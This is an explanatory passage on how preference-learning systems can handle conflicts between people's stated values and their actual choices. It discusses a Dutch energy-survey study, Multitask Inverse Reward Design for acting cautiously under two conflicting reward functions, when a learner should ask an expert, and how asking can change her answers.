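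Liscio and colleagues used a 2020 survey about energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. The 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six policies, and 876 of them explained at least one of their choices. Annotators had already marked which values each explanation mentioned, and the researchers kept the five most frequent: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination. They treated a value as relevant to a policy if at least 20 explanations of that policy mentioned it.

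To rank a person's values from choices alone, they scored each value by adding up the points the person had given to the policies it was relevant to. Suppose someone gives 30 points to having the municipality take the lead, 40 to letting residents do it themselves, 10 to leaving it to the market and 20 to large-scale generation in a few places. Cost-effectiveness then scores 100, nature 90, leadership and cooperation 80 each, and self-determination 70.

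Suppose the person explains the 30 points by mentioning only leadership. That conflicts with the ranking, which puts cost-effectiveness and nature above leadership. The method therefore treats those two values as irrelevant to this person's support for that policy and subtracts 30 points from each. Cost-effectiveness drops to 70 and nature to 60, which leaves leadership and cooperation tied for first. The method breaks ties in favour of a value the person mentioned, so leadership comes first.

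To test the methods, two evaluators read participants' choices and explanations and judged which of two values each participant cared about more. Where the evaluators agreed, the full method matched their judgment 2.64 times as often as the ranking from choices alone. By this measure, addressing inconsistencies improved the estimates.

That is weaker evidence for trusting words than it seems. The evaluators had read the explanations, so they may simply have believed them, and nobody asked the participants whether the rankings were right. The evaluators agreed on only 45% of the 269 comparisons they both made. The ranking from choices was also easy to beat. It put cost-effectiveness first for everyone, whatever they had chosen, because cost-effectiveness counted as relevant to all six policies. A ranking based only on explanations did nearly as well as the full method.

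Liscio and colleagues also proposed a way to decide whom to ask when time is short. The system would start with the people whose choices and explanations gave the most different rankings and ask them whether it had read their explanations correctly. If it had, they could reflect on the conflict and change their choices or add to their explanations. Checking the reading first is sensible because some conflicts are only the system's misreadings.

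The researchers tested only the first step, and only in simulation. They used annotators' labels in place of participants' answers to train the language model that identifies values in the explanations. Choosing people by the size of the conflict worked about as well as choosing them at random or choosing the explanations the model was least sure about. It tended to select people who had written little, because a ranking based on one or two explanations is mostly ties and can differ greatly from a ranking based on choices. A large measured conflict may therefore mean only that someone wrote little. The experiment doesn't show whether asking participants about their conflicts would help.

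### Acting before the conflict is resolved

The learner may have to act before anyone resolves the conflict. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that when two sources point to different reward functions, the learner should keep a range of possibilities open. Suppose Alice says she wants the shortest flight but has usually bought cheap ones. Four flights are available: nine hours for $1, five hours for $2, two hours for $6, and one hour for $9. Her words favour the one-hour flight, while her past choices favour the $1 flight. But she may also want some balance of speed and price, and each of the middle flights is best for some balance. A good assistant would therefore treat all four as possible and check with her before booking.

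Their method, called Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), builds such a range in three steps:

1. It works out how an agent would behave under each of the two reward functions.
2. It mixes the two kinds of behaviour in a random proportion, such as 30% of one and 70% of the other.
3. It infers a single reward function that would explain the mixture, then repeats the process with other proportions.

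If the two reward functions were added together, the one with larger numbers would dominate the sum even if it were no better supported. Working with behaviour avoids this problem. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also prove that, under their model of how the agent plans, following any reward function in the range is no worse than following the worse of the original two. This guarantee is modest, since both of the originals may be bad.

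To act on this range, the agent considers how much each action would reduce what it could still achieve under each possible reward function, compared with doing nothing. It averages these losses over the range and picks the action with the highest

expected value − λ × average loss

where a larger λ makes the agent more cautious. In a simulated kitchen, one reward function favours cake and the other avocado toast, and both need dough. The agent should make the dough and then stop, because its next step would rule one of them out. A hiring system could behave in a similar way by putting forward the applicants favoured by the manager's words as well as those favoured by her choices, and leaving every rejection to a person.

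How cautious to be depends on how wrong the two sources might be. In another version of the kitchen, one source strongly favours cake, the other strongly favours toast, and both mildly favour pasta, which needs flour that hasn't been made into dough. If the person must want cake, toast or something in between, making dough is safe. But if each source is wrong about its favourite, the person wants pasta and the dough has wasted the flour. A variant called MIRD-IF allows for this by taking the weight for each food from either source independently, so its agent leaves the flour alone, which is safer but gets less done. Neither method can do much about a mistake that both sources share. If the manager's words and choices are both biased against people who have taken time off to raise children, combining them won't remove the bias. The researchers also tested these methods only in the toy kitchen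 and acknowledge that larger problems could take too much computation.

A learner should ask the expert what she wants when the answer is expected to improve its recommendation by more than her time is worth. Suppose a reviewer can fund one of three proposals. They are worth 10, 7 and 0 to her if she wants novelty, and 0, 7 and 10 if she wants feasibility. If the learner thinks the two are equally likely, the expected values are 5, 7 and 5, so it should recommend the second proposal. If it could ask her and rely on the answer, it would always recommend a proposal worth 10, so asking is worth up to 3 points of her time. If it is already 95% sure that she wants novelty, the first proposal has an expected value of 9.5, and asking is worth only half a point. A learner that has become almost certain by counting the same reason repeatedly will therefore calculate that asking is worth almost nothing,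 even though its certainty is unjustified and it still needs to ask.

### When asking clarifies and when it changes the answer

Showing an expert the conflict can change her criteria as well as reveal them, especially if they were still forming as she judged. Suppose the learner tells the hiring manager that she picked the applicant from the university in 30 of 40 pairs. In the next 40 pairs of the same kind, she picks that applicant 21 times. A drop this large would be fairly unusual by chance. She may have dropped a habit she never approved of, or she may be trying not to look biased now that she knows her choices are being counted. A learner that pooled all 80 choices would estimate that she picks the applicant from the university 64% of the time, which doesn't describe her well either before or after she was told.

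The learner can tell these effects apart more easily by separating the choices she made before the question from those she made after it. Suppose she answers that she cares about the year-long project. If that explanation predicts choices she made before anyone raised the subject, including some the learner never showed her, the question probably clarified what she was already doing. If it predicts only her later choices, the question probably changed how she chooses. To check whether she is putting on a show, the firm could look at her decisions some months later, when nobody is asking her about the university.

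When an interview changes what people say they value, the change may be an improvement. Participants in the study by Klingefjord and colleagues reported leaving with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. In the news-feed study, one participant said the interview had made them realise that they didn't always care about or agree with what their feed showed them. An interviewer can't tell from such answers whether people have discovered a value they already held or just adopted a new one. The difference may not matter much for a system that will act on their behalf from now on, but a learner could badly misinterpret their old choices if it assumes the new value was behind them.

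The wording of the question also matters. In the experiments with swapped photographs, people often defended choices they never made, so a learner that wrongly tells the manager "you prefer this university" could prompt her to explain a preference she doesn't have. If she does have it, asking "Why do you favour these applicants?" could lead her to invent a respectable reason. The learner would be safer first asking what she meant by "skill", then giving her new pairs to judge, with the university shown in some and hidden in others. It could then show her the pattern, with the applications so she can check it, and let her say that she doesn't know why she chose as she did.

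Sometimes someone other than the expert should decide what the learner does. If the manager looks at the evidence and says she does want people from her old university, the learner knows her intent. But the firm should decide whether the learner acts on it, because the firm may have told applicants that it hires on skill.
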